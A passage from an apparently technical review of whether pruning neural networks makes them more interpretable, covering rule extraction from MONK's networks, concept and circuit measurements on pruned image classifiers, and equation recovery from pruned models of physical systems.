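scores a round shape as 1, a square one as 0 and an octagonal one as −1, and subtracts the body's score from the head's. It is zero exactly when the shapes match. Two hidden units $P$ and $Q$ and an output unit are then enough to express the rule:

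$$P = 1 \text{ if } D - 3j > 0.5, \qquad Q = 1 \text{ if } -D - 3j > 0.5, \qquad \text{output} = 1 \text{ if } P + Q < 0.5 .$$

$P$ is on when the head has the higher score and $Q$ when the body does. A red jacket keeps both off, because $D$ never exceeds 2. For example, a robot with an octagonal head, a round body and a green jacket has $D = -2$, so $Q$ is on and the output is off. If its jacket is red, the two sums are −5 and −1, so both hidden units stay off and the output is on.

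This hand-built network has 15 weights, including the constants. The trained network that Hassibi and Stork used as their baseline had 58, and Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced them to 14. Thrun and his co-authors had trained the baseline networks with weight decay, a penalty that already pulls weights towards zero. The accuracy was the same before and after pruning on all three problems, without any retraining:

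| Problem | Weights before | Weights after | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 93.4% | 97.2% |

The rule in the third problem is "the jacket is green and the robot holds a sword, or the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal", and some of the training labels are deliberately wrong. Four weights cannot express this rule, which depends on at least four inputs and also needs a connection to the output. The second half alone, "not blue and not octagonal", misclassifies 12 of the 432 robots, an accuracy of 97.2%. The table gives the same accuracy for the four-weight network, so that network probably computes only the second half. The unpruned network also had this accuracy and probably missed the first half too. If so, reading the pruned network would show what the original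 network learned from the data, including what it got wrong.

### From a pruned network to a written rule

Hassibi and Stork based their hope for intelligible networks on the MONK's results, claiming that the logical rules behind the data "can be recovered from the pruned network", for instance by Towell and Shavlik's published methods. They printed a diagram of the pruned network for the first problem, but no extracted rules. In *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues pruned networks for the same three problems, ending with 16 weights instead of 15 on the second, and again reported no rule extraction. The abstract of a conference paper by Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) repeats that pruning can in some cases enable rule extraction. Without published rules, the claim is best treated as a prediction.

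The prediction was reasonable, because extracting rules from a pruned network takes much less computation. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, treat every unit as a switch that is either on or off. Extracting rules then means finding the combinations of inputs whose weights add up to more than the unit's threshold. A direct search has to consider every subset of the incoming connections. A hidden unit with all 17 MONK's inputs has 131,072 subsets, while one with five inputs, like $P$ or $Q$, has only 32.

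Towell and Shavlik's own method avoids most of this search. It groups connections with similar weights, gives all the connections in a group their average weight, drops groups that cannot affect the unit, and readjusts the thresholds. One of their examples is a unit that is on if

$$5.1 \times (\text{number true among } B, C, D, E) + 3.5 \times (\text{number true among } X, Y, Z) > 10 .$$

A program can rewrite this as three rules. The unit is on if at least two of the first four inputs are true, if at least one of those four and two of $X$, $Y$, $Z$ are true, or if $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are all true.

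They tested the method on two DNA problems: recognising promoters, short sequences at which a cell starts to read a gene, and finding the points at which cells cut out superfluous DNA. On the training examples, the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network in 99% of cases for promoters and 93% for the cutting points. But when the network was wrong, the rules matched its answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for the cutting points. The rules therefore summarise the network's correct behaviour well but would be of little help to an auditor looking for its mistakes.

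These networks also had an advantage over the MONK's networks, because Towell and Shavlik had built them from rules in the biological literature. Many units therefore had a name and a purpose before training began, and the method assumes that training does not change those purposes much. Towell and Shavlik call extracting rules from arbitrary networks extremely difficult. The hand-built MONK's network illustrates the difficulty, because none of its units stands for "same shape". A program that wrote one rule per unit would report that $P$ is on if the jacket is not red and either the head is round and the body isn't, or the head is square and the body octagonal. The rule for $Q$ would be the same with head and body swapped. Both rules would be correct, but a person would still have to notice that together they mean "the shapes differ".

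Rudy Setiono made pruning an explicit part of rule extraction. One of his algorithms removes units one at a time and stops when the error gets much worse, which leaves fewer units to turn into rules.

### Removing whole units

The idea of removing units to find rules is older than either second-order method. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, define the relevance of unit $i$ as

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i},$$

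where $E$ is the network's error on the training set. Instead of measuring this for every unit, they multiply each unit's output by a factor $\alpha_i$, which is normally 1, and use the slope of the error at that point, $-\partial E/\partial \alpha_i$, as an estimate of what would happen at $\alpha_i = 0$. The program removes the unit with the lowest estimate, retrains the network and repeats.

In one test, the network had to tell eastbound trains from westbound trains using seven features. Two rules do this perfectly: eastbound trains are those with both a long car and a triangular load, or equivalently those with an open car or white wheels. Six of the seven features correlate with the direction, and the trained network used nearly all of them. When Mozer and Smolensky cut the inputs to two, the network kept one of the two correct pairs in all 100 runs. Removing inputs at random would leave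 a correct pair 9.5% of the time, since 2 of the 21 possible pairs are correct.

The pruned network therefore follows a short, correct rule, but the original network followed a different one that mixed almost all the features. Someone who examines only one pruned network also wouldn't learn that a second rule works equally well. This is the same problem as with $1.25\,x_2$ and $2.44\,x_1$, except that here both answers are exactly right.

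Another test has four inputs and a rule with one exception. The output should be on if $A$ and $B$ are both on, and also if all four inputs are off. After training, one hidden unit detects the rule and the other the exception. The average relevance over 100 runs was 1.49 for the first and 0.17 for the second, so pruning would remove the exception unit first. The pruned network would follow a simple rule that is right in 15 of 16 cases. Mozer and Smolensky regard this as a benefit, since one may prefer a simple network that is right 95% of the time to a complex one that is always right. It is a serious drawback for someone checking a network for rare failures, because the deleted unit handles the sort of case they are looking for.

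### Why the estimates fail for large removals

All of these methods predict the effect of a deletion from the slope or curvature of the error at the trained network. In *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017) compared such predictions with brute force, which switches off each unit in turn and measures the error. They removed whole units, without retraining, from networks trained on handwritten digits, the cosine function and simple shapes.

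Every method, including brute force, failed almost immediately when the units were ranked once and removed in that order. Two units that do the same job each look dispensable while the other is present, so a ranking made before the first deletion soon becomes wrong. When the remaining units were ranked again after every removal, brute force could remove almost 60% of the 100 units in a one-layer digit network, and about 40% in a two-layer network, without a major loss in performance. The second-order estimate did better than the first-order one on digits but clearly worse than brute force. On the two shape problems, it came very close to brute force.

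A small calculation shows how an estimate can go wrong. Suppose an output unit should give 1, and it computes $\sigma(8\alpha - 4)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The 8 is the contribution of one hidden unit, and $\alpha$ fades that unit out from 1 to 0. The error is $E(\alpha) = \tfrac12\big(1 - \sigma(8\alpha - 4)\big)^2$. The first-order estimate of the increase after removal is $-E'(1)$, and the second-order estimate adds $\tfrac12 E''(1)$:

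| | Rise in error when the unit goes |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.003 |
| Second-order estimate | 0.022 |
| Actual rise | 0.482 |

The hidden unit is essential, since without it the output falls from 0.98 to 0.02. Both estimates fail to reflect this because $\sigma$ is nearly flat at $z = 4$, so a small reduction in the unit's output changes almost nothing. The steep part of the curve lies halfway between the trained network and the pruned one, and the slope and curvature at the starting point don't capture it. Sharma and his co-authors plotted the error as they gradually reduced units' outputs to zero, and concluded that the curves were too complex to approximate with straight lines or parabolas. Mozer and Smolensky had a related problem with the squared error. Its slope almost disappears once an output is close to its target, which led their estimate to rank the exception above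 the rule, so they used the absolute error for relevance instead.

Sharma and his co-authors estimated the effect of each unit separately and left the remaining weights alone, so the comparison does not test Optimal Brain Surgeon itself. Their method is closer to Optimal Brain Damage applied to units. Deleting a unit with all its connections is also a much larger change than deleting a single small weight. But Hassibi and colleagues saw signs that the approximation may have broken down in their own method too. On a noisy classification task, a network with 64 weights behaved poorly after Optimal Brain Surgeon had removed 24. Stopping at the lowest test error, after 22 removals, would have avoided the problem but left 42 weights, too many for someone who wanted a network small enough to read.

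### Tasks without a short rule

Hassibi and Stork also tested pruning on a realistic problem, using a version of NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text. They started with 5,546 weights and a test error of 5,259 (on their own scale), pruned the network to 2,438 weights, retrained it and pruned it again. The final network had 1,560 weights and a test error of 4,701, about 11% lower. Some of the improvement may come from the retraining. They did not report trying to interpret the remaining weights, and English pronunciation has no short rule to look for in them.

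The MONK's networks were different because a short rule existed and every input had a name that could appear in it. Neither fact had much to do with pruning. If a weight from the input "jacket is blue" survives pruning, the reader knows at once which property of the robot matters. These tests are good evidence that pruning can bring out a short rule over named inputs when the network has learned one, but they give no reason to expect pruning to make a network readable when its task has no such rule.

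The digit network of Sharma and colleagues has no known short rule, and its inputs have no useful names. Each image has 400 pixels, so even after brute-force pruning of 60 of the 100 units, the remaining 40 have about 16,000 weights in total, each attached to a single pixel.

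## Measurements on pruned image classifiers

Researchers who prune image classifiers compare the pruned network with the original on some measure of interpretability. They cannot search the pruned network for a known rule, because nobody can write down a short rule for recognising, for example, an alligator in a photograph. Most of the networks in these studies learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes.

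### Units that match human concepts

Network dissection, the method of Zhou, Bau and colleagues, compares the regions where a unit is unusually active with regions that people have labelled. In a convolutional network such as ResNet50, each unit produces a grid of activations, one for each part of the image. A unit counts as unusually active where its activation is in its top 0.5% across all positions in all images. For example, suppose a unit is unusually active on 10,000 pixels, people have labelled 15,000 pixels as "dog", and 1,500 pixels are in both groups. Dividing the 1,500 shared pixels by the 23,500 pixels in either group gives 0.064, which is slightly above the cutoff of 0.05, so the unit counts as a dog detector.

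Frankle and Bau applied this method to 2,048 units in the last group of layers of ResNet50, using three networks with different starting weights. The number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts they matched stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained, which was also the smallest size at which the pruned network was as accurate as the original. Below that size, accuracy and interpretability declined together, and concepts such as objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler ones. Frankle and Bau concluded that weights unnecessary for accuracy were also unnecessary for interpretability, and that removing them neither revealed nor hid concepts.

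Although the totals stayed stable, many individual units changed. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept, so only a little over half of the original labels remained correct. Some of this change may come from the extensive retraining. Frankle and Bau don't report results for an unpruned network that went through the same retraining, which would have shown how much of the change was due to pruning.

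*Concept-Monitor* (2023), a study of how neurons develop during training, pruned a network, reset the surviving weights to their random starting values, and counted the interpretable neurons before retraining. The number increased as pruning progressed. Since the surviving weights had been reset, the increase must have come from the choice of which weights to delete. Some neurons became detectors of simple concepts such as colours, while the number of texture detectors fell.

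von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used a different score on GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. The Mechanistic Interpretability Score, which Zimmermann and colleagues developed, starts from images that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly. A program then checks whether new images that activate the unit strongly look more like the first group than the second. A high score means that someone who has seen the examples could probably predict which images activate the unit.

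The researchers removed single weights, whole channels or the input connections of channels, and found a correlation of only 0.092 between the share of weights removed and the score. They also came to doubt the score, because networks that were pruned but not retrained could score highly even with 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The researchers' explanation is that a network whose units sort images by colour is predictable but useless as a classifier.

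The output layer gave another reason to doubt the score. Each unit there stands for one class, so the images that activate it most should be easy to recognise as a group, yet these units scored low in every model. In the three pruned models that von Rad and Seuffert examined more closely, a unit's score was also unrelated to how accurately the network recognised its class. The lack of a correlation between the score and pruning is therefore weak evidence, since a score that stays high when a network stops working might also fail to reflect a real change in interpretability.

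### Maps of important pixels

Other studies look at attribution maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to a network's answer. Grad-CAM, a common method, takes the activation grids from a late layer, weights each grid by how much the class score would rise if its activations rose, and adds the weighted grids together.

*Smaller is Better* (2025), a paper on vehicle AI, argues that pruning should make such maps clearer because a simpler function has more stable gradients. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) supports this for light and moderate pruning, which made the maps more focused and faithful. But heavy pruning merged distinct concepts into mixtures of visual patterns, even though the networks stayed accurate.

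The effect also depends on the type of network. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, repeatedly removed the smallest weights from four classifiers and measured how much of each map fell within a human-drawn outline of the object. Accuracy and map quality both improved in ResNet18 at 15% sparsity and in ResNet50 at 25.8%. A standard vision transformer did not improve on both measures at any sparsity level. As accuracy fell at higher sparsity, the convolutional networks' maps stayed about as good or improved, while the transformers' maps generally got worse.

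This measure assumes that a good map highlights the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and score poorly, while a misleading map that highlights the boat could score well. A higher score after pruning could mean that the network relies more on the object, or only that the map looks more sensible.

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, avoid this assumption by comparing the pruned network's map with the dense network's. Using chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, they calculated the overlap between the most important 20% of pixels in each map. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.11. Under magnitude pruning, the maps stayed similar at low and moderate sparsity and then changed abruptly. They changed more gradually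 with SNIP, a method that scores weights by the slope of the loss. But the SNIP networks were finetuned after pruning and the magnitude-pruned networks were not, so, as Khalid and colleagues point out, the comparison mixes the effect of the pruning method with that of recovery through finetuning.

Pruning can also change which concepts a network uses for a class. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (2023), the three main concepts behind a skin-cancer classifier's "malignant" label were all clinically relevant before pruning. With 23% of the weights left, one of the main concepts was a pigment pattern that is irrelevant to malignancy.

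### Modules in the wiring

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), by Filan, Hod and colleagues, instead uses only the weights. If a network consists of modules, an engineer could study each module separately and then combine the results. The researchers suspected that pruning would encourage modules because pressure to save connections may have led to modules in biology.

Their measure is the normalised cut. For a division of the units into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, it is

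$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \text{rest})}{\text{vol}(X_i)} .$$

$W(X_i, \text{rest})$ is the total absolute weight of the connections that leave the group. $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total absolute weight of each unit's connections, summed over the units in the group. A low cut means most connections stay inside their groups.

Finding the division with the lowest cut is intractable for large networks, so the researchers approximate it with spectral clustering. Let $A$ be the matrix of absolute weights between units and $D$ the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $A$. They compute the first few eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D - A)$ and use each unit's entries as its coordinates. This places strongly connected units close together, and a standard clustering algorithm then groups nearby units.

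Suppose inputs $a$ and $b$ feed outputs $c$ and $d$. The weights from $a$ to $c$ and from $b$ to $d$ are 3, and the two cross connections have weight 1. With the groups $\{a, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$, each group has a volume of 8, and connections with a total weight of 2 leave it, so the cut is $2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5$. Of the six ways to arrange these weights, two have a best cut of 0.5 and four have a best cut of 1.07, for an average of 0.88. The network's cut is 0.38 below this average, a difference that Zhang calls the modularity gap.

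| | Before pruning | After removing the two small weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cut of the network | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average cut of shuffled copies | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Modularity gap | 0.38 | 0.89 |

The gap more than doubles, although the two strong weights have not changed. If we shuffle only the surviving weights among the surviving positions, nothing changes because both weights are 3, so the gap is zero. The measured structure therefore comes entirely from which weights pruning removed.

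Filan and his co-authors trained simple networks with four hidden layers on small images, pruned them to 90% sparsity, and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. For handwritten digits, 7 of 10 networks had a lower cut than all their copies, and for pictures of clothing all 10 did. For small photographs only 1 of 10 did, and 5 were less modular than all their copies. The differences were often small. The average cut for digits was 2.00, compared with 2.04 for the copies, and the researchers described the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

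They also trained networks on random pixels with random labels. Networks that memorised the labels became about as modular as those trained on images of clothing, while networks that couldn't learn anything mostly didn't. Learning therefore seems to encourage modules, but the modules need not correspond to anything a person could understand, since random images contain no concepts.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to convolutional networks. Pruning did not make small ones more modular relative to shuffled copies. Large ImageNet classifiers were more modular than their shuffled copies even without pruning. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether modules have distinct functions by measuring how much a network's performance depends on each module and how consistently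 the module's neurons respond to the same features. The results suggest that clustering the weights can reveal some specialised modules.

### Pruned vision transformers and a finetuned control

*Sparse but Not Simpler* brings these measures together. Zhang pruned DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and repeated the main tests on a related model, DeiT-B. The study compares models at five levels: weights, single neurons, sparse autoencoder features, circuits and attribution maps. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers hope this makes each one stand for a single concept.

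Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, either by magnitude or with Wanda, which ranks weights by their size times the size of their input. Zhang then trained the pruned models for two more passes through ImageNet, some on the labels and others to imitate the dense model's predictions (distillation). As a control, an unpruned copy was also trained on the labels for two more passes. The table shows the main results, except those on circuits, for DeiT-III pruned with Wanda and trained on the labels.

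| | Dense | Finetuned dense | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well single neurons separate a class | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| How well autoencoder features separate a class | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not compared |
| Advantage of attribution maps over random maps | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

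Pruning made only the weights simpler. The modularity gap grew as more weights were removed, and finetuning alone did not change it. With 70% of weights removed, most of the added structure comes from which weights are missing, as in the four-unit example. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

A neuron score of 0.5 means that the neuron cannot separate the class from other images, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Finetuning alone lowered the score from 0.853 to 0.773, while the pruned model scored 0.791, slightly better than the finetuned dense model. Without the finetuned dense model as a control, the drop from 0.853 to 0.791 would look like damage from pruning. Pruning had the opposite effect on this score in DeiT-B, which suggests that there is no general rule.

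The results for autoencoder features also depend partly on finetuning. Between 68% and 86% of the features in these autoencoders were never active, and the autoencoders reconstructed the pruned models' activations less accurately. Small differences in these results are therefore hard to interpret.

To test the maps, Zhang deleted pixels in order of their supposed importance and recorded the model's confidence. If confidence falls quickly, the map has presumably found the right pixels. Confidence fell faster in pruned models, but this doesn't show that their maps were better, because it also fell faster when the pixels were deleted in random order. At 90% sparsity, the real maps had almost no advantage over random ones. The pruned models were more fragile. After mean ablation of a random 10% of nodes, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the model with 70% of its weights removed kept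 half, and the one with 90% removed kept 2%.

### Why the circuits look smaller

Zhang searched for a class circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes. A class circuit is a set of nodes that is enough to reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belongs to that class. The search used a mask and mean ablation, and its target was the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, because a circuit scored against the labels could do well by correcting the model's mistakes. Zhang also restricted layer normalisation, a rescaling step in the transformer that can let a few nodes substitute for many.

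A circuit can always be made smaller by accepting lower accuracy, so circuits must be compared at equal fidelity. For each class, Zhang took the lowest kappa that any model's circuit reached as the target, then trimmed the other circuits to the smallest size that still reached it. The average target was 0.69. For American alligators, trimming reduced the dense model's circuit from 16.7% of all nodes to 15.8%.

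| Model | Average circuit size, share of nodes |
|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0% |
| 70% pruned, distillation | 15.6% |
| 70% pruned, label training | 15.8% |
| 90% pruned, distillation | 15.9% |
| 90% pruned, label training | 15.8% |

The average dense circuit has about 11,100 of the model's 74,160 nodes, far too many to read one by one, and the pruned circuits have 400 to 600 more. Finetuning explains part of the increase. In a separate comparison, finetuning alone added 0.24 percentage points to circuit size, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58.

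The evidence that pruned circuits are no smaller than dense ones is stronger than the evidence that they are larger, since no setting that Zhang tried produced a clear decrease. When ablated nodes received activations from other images instead of averages, the distilled 90% model's circuits no longer differed clearly in size from the dense model's. Showing all training images of the class first made this model's circuits 6.1 points larger than the dense ones, compared with 1.5 points for a shuffled order on the same 20 classes. Without the restriction on layer normalisation, pruned circuits looked slightly smaller, but the result was too uncertain to establish a decrease.

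Counted by weights, however, circuits are much smaller in the pruned models. The weights that feed the nodes of an average circuit make up 22.8% of all weights in the dense model. After 70% pruning, they make up 24.2% of the surviving weights, which is $0.30 \times 24.2\% = 7.3\%$ of the original number of weights, about a third as many as in the dense circuit. After 90% pruning, they make up 24.9% of the surviving weights, or $0.10 \times 24.9\% = 2.5\%$ of the original number, about a ninth as many as in the dense circuit.

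The circuits lost weights because the whole model did, and nodes picked at random would have lost them at a similar rate. A reader therefore has fewer connections to trace but at least as many nodes to explain as before.

### Putting the pruned weights back

A circuit's size means little if the circuit misses what the class depends on. Zhang tested for this by repairing a damaged model. The test starts with DeiT-III after 70% of its weights are removed in one step without retraining, so the missing weights cause all the damage. The damage to each class is the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives that class on images belonging to it.

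Zhang then restored the original values of pruned weights inside the dense model's circuit for the class. A weight counts as inside if both nodes it connects belong to the circuit. The restored weights were about 4% of the weights in the transformer's blocks. As controls, Zhang restored the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes. Another control restored weights from outside the circuit that were in the same layers and had similar pruning scores.

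Restoring the weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda pruning and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, summed over all classes. None of the controls undid more than 42%. The American alligator class had the most damage, with accuracy falling from 92% to 48%. Its accuracy returned to 92% after Zhang restored the weights in its circuit.

The control with similar pruning scores sometimes had too few weights to choose from. In a stricter version for Wanda, Zhang restored exactly equal numbers of weights in every layer and score range. The class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage, compared with 8% for weights outside it. Choosing weights by their individual importance for the class was not enough to match this result, as the best of five such rankings undid about 65% of the damage.

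This is good evidence that the dense circuits identify weights that a class depends on. Classes with larger dense circuits also tended to lose more accuracy in models pruned to 90%. However, the test does not show that anyone could explain what the circuits compute, and Zhang did not repeat it with the circuits found in pruned models.

### Whether sparse training could do better

Zhang suggests that the timing of sparsity matters. A network trained with few weights can learn a computation suited to that limit, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation learned without it. Neither Wanda nor magnitude pruning takes into account which class a weight serves, so neither favours separating the classes. The hypothesis is consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose weight-sparse language models had circuits with about 16 times fewer edges than dense ones. But those were different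 models on different tasks. A more direct test, which Zhang has not done, would be to train the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

Frankle and Bau's results fit the hypothesis less well. The researchers removed up to 83% of a network's weights and repeated most of its training. The pruned networks lost no accuracy, but they developed no more interpretable units than the original. They may not have been sparse enough, or the remaining weights may have already fixed the network's original organisation when retraining began. Pruning may also have made circuits smaller without changing the number of interpretable units.

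Zhang's study is a single-author preprint on two closely related models, and it covers only the removal of individual weights. The circuit comparisons use 100 classes for one model and 20 for the other. The reported uncertainty covers variation between classes, but not between repeated runs of the finetuning or the search. Zhang discloses that the language model Claude wrote the code and ran the experiments. Zhang had not yet released the code with the preprint, so independent replication would be valuable.

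No published study appears to prune an image classifier with the second-order method Optimal Brain Surgeon, or one of its layer-wise successors, and then measure the classifier's interpretability. The closest work is by Khalid and colleagues, who include a method called GraSP. It scores weight $i$ by $-(Hg)_i\, w_i$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $g$ the gradient. Unlike Optimal Brain Surgeon, GraSP uses second derivatives to keep weights that help later training, and it does not adjust the other weights to compensate for a deletion. The attribution maps of the GraSP networks changed at low sparsity and then stayed fairly stable.

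The missing experiment would be feasible, since Wu and colleagues have already pruned DeiT models with SparseGPT. In Zhang's results, magnitude pruning to 70% enlarged the circuits by 2.12 percentage points, while Wanda, which takes the size of the inputs into account, enlarged them by 0.82. If methods that better preserve each layer's output also disturb the circuits less, SparseGPT should enlarge them less than Wanda does, though they would still be no smaller than the dense model's circuits.

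## Equations read from pruned models of physical systems

Pruning is most likely to produce a readable result when the network models a physical system. The inputs and outputs are named physical quantities, and the rule connecting them may be short, as in the MONK's problems. Researchers can simulate a system with known equations, train a model on the data, and check whether the equations they recover match the originals. When they don't know the law, they can test a recovered equation in a new experiment.

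### Sparse regression over a list of terms

The simplest method has no hidden layers. Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics (SINDy), which Brunton and colleagues introduced in 2016, starts from recordings of a system's state and a list of candidate terms such as $x$, $x^2$ and $xy$. Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*, write the regression as

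$$\dot X \approx \Theta(X)\,\Xi .$$

Each row of $\dot X$ holds the rates of change at one moment, each column of $\Theta(X)$ holds the values of one candidate term, and each column of $\Xi$ holds the coefficients of one equation. The program finds the coefficients by least squares, sets those smaller than a threshold $\lambda$ in absolute value to zero, and refits the rest. It repeats this until the set of terms stops changing. This amounts to magnitude pruning of a one-layer network, with an exact refit after every round.

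A standard test is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in a heated fluid:

$$\dot x = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot y = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot z = xy - \tfrac83 z .$$

If the candidate terms are a constant, the three variables and all products of two variables, each of the three equations has 10 possible terms. SINDy should keep seven of the 30 coefficients and set the rest to zero. The smallest of the seven have an absolute value of 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep all seven, but a threshold of 2 would delete $-y$, $-xz$ and $xy$. Too low a threshold keeps terms that only fit noise.

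The right threshold depends on the units, as it does for magnitude pruning in general. Recording all three variables in units 100 times smaller reduces the coefficients of $xz$ and $xy$ from 1 to 0.01, so a threshold of 0.5 deletes them. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues recommend rescaling the columns of $\Theta(X)$ when the candidates differ greatly in size.

The researcher also has to choose variables in which the law is short. A camera that films a pendulum records the horizontal and vertical position of the weight, and the equations in those coordinates are complicated. If the angle $\theta$ is used instead, the equation for a pendulum of unit length has a single term on the right, $\ddot\theta = -g\sin\theta$. SINDy also needs rates of change, which sensors rarely measure directly, and computing them from the measurements amplifies noise. A ripple of amplitude 0.01 and angular frequency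 100 in the measurements becomes a ripple of amplitude 1 in their derivative.

The list of candidates grows quickly with the number of variables. Racioppo (2026), in *AC-SINDy*, replaces it with a small network that alternates weighted sums with multiplications. The term $xz$ then arises when pruning reduces one sum to $x$ and another to $z$, and the network multiplies them. Weight size is a poor guide to importance in such a network, since $(2x)(z/2)$ is the same as $xz$. Racioppo therefore fixes the scale of each feature and scores each weight by

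$$\left| w\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right| ,$$

a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change without it. The program prunes whenever the training loss levels off, finetunes the network, and finally selects the version with the lowest loss on validation data. This timing may make the ranking unreliable, because the slopes are close to zero near a minimum.

Racioppo tested the method on a system with two variables, with and without noise in the measurements:

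| | $\dot x$ | $\dot y$ |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | $-0.1x + y$ | $-2x - 0.1y - 0.5xy - 0.025y^2$ |
| Recovered without noise | $-0.11x + 1.00y$ | $-1.93x - 0.11y - 0.50xy - 0.029y^2$ |
| Recovered with noise | $-0.08x + 0.55y$ | $-2.14x - 0.57xy + 0.04x^2$ |

Without noise, the method found every term. With noise, it lost two terms, added a false one and nearly halved the coefficient of $y$ in the first equation. Racioppo calls the coefficient errors minor, but the equations imply that small oscillations take about 30% longer in the recovered system than in the true one and die out at less than half the rate. On the Lorenz system, the method identified the main interactions but also produced some false terms, even without noise.

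### Networks built from elementary functions

A network can also build its own terms from the functions that physicists use in formulas. *Sparse Interpretable Deep Learning with LIES Networks for Symbolic Regression* (Montazerin, Al Aawar and colleagues, 2025) puts four units in each layer: a logarithm, an identity, an exponential and a sine. The network can multiply by combining logarithms and exponentials, since $ab = e^{\ln a + \ln b}$ for positive numbers. *SMILE* (Montazerin, Ortega and Srivastava, 2026) describes a later version with a fifth unit that raises each input to a trainable power and multiplies the results directly.

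The electric force between two charges $q_1$ and $q_2$ at a distance $r$ shows how this works. Its formula is $q_1 q_2 / (4\pi\epsilon r^2)$, where $\epsilon$ describes the material between the charges. The multiplication unit computes

$$q_1^{w_1}\, q_2^{w_2}\, \epsilon^{w_3}\, r^{w_4} ,$$

and a later weight scales the result. Training has to bring the powers to 1, 1, −1 and −2 and the scale to $1/(4\pi)$, or about 0.08. Pruning has to disconnect the other four units. A reader can then copy the formula straight from the weights.

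LIES trains with a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, then deletes a weight $w$ if $|w\,\partial O/\partial w|$ is below 0.01 for every training example, where $O$ is the network's output. This criterion is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. With Hassibi and Stork's approximation to the Hessian, the saliency of $w$ is half the average of $(w\,\partial O/\partial w)^2$ over the examples. LIES uses the largest value instead of the average, so a weight that matters for only a few inputs is more likely to be kept. SMILE prunes by brute force, which is practical because its networks have only one or two hidden layers of five units. At each step, it deletes the connection or unit whose removal worsens the fit least, and it stops when the next deletion would make the fit noticeably worse. Both methods then refit the remaining constants and round them to simple values where this barely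 changes the output.

Montazerin and colleagues tested LIES on 61 of 100 formulas from Feynman's physics lectures. They left out formulas with more than four variables and some with trigonometric functions, which the method handles badly. At least one of three runs found the correct formula in 30 of the 61 cases, ignoring differences of an added or multiplied constant. They then used these 30 formulas to test which steps mattered. The full method succeeded in 98.9% of runs, but this is weak evidence of how it would do on new formulas, because they had chosen the 30 that it had already solved. Without the pruning step based on $\partial O/\partial w$, every run exceeded the time limit because too many tiny coefficients remained in the formula. Without the final refit, only 20% of runs succeeded.

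On a larger set of 119 physics formulas, SMILE came third in exact recovery on clean data, behind the competing methods PySR and ParFam. With noise added, its recovery rate fell by at most 8%, compared with more than 30% for those two, and it was the best method at the highest noise level. SMILE recovered the formula for the electric force at every noise level, but the bell curve $e^{-\theta^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ only from clean data. Montazerin and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to pruning and rounding, which discard small, unstable terms. The same steps could also discard a small term that is real, like the $-0.025y^2$ that disappeared in Racioppo's noisy test.

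### Reading the network and recovering the law

A formula can describe a network accurately and still be wrong about the physics. In *A train—prune—readout—rewrite workflow for interpretable quantum learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) check for this by separating two steps. They first write the whole pruned network as one exact expression, which is far too long to understand. A search program then looks for a short formula that gives nearly the same outputs.

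They trained one network to predict the purity of a qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, and another to predict its entropy. Purity measures how definite the qubit's state is, and entropy measures how uncertain it is. The inputs include the probabilities $x_1$ and $x_4$ of the two possible measurement results and a complex number $x_2$, which describes the interference between them. For purity, the short formula was very close to the true one:

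$$\text{true: } 1 - 2x_1x_4 + 2|x_2|^2, \qquad \text{found: } 1.0003 - 1.9839\,x_1x_4 + 1.9246\,|x_2|^2 .$$

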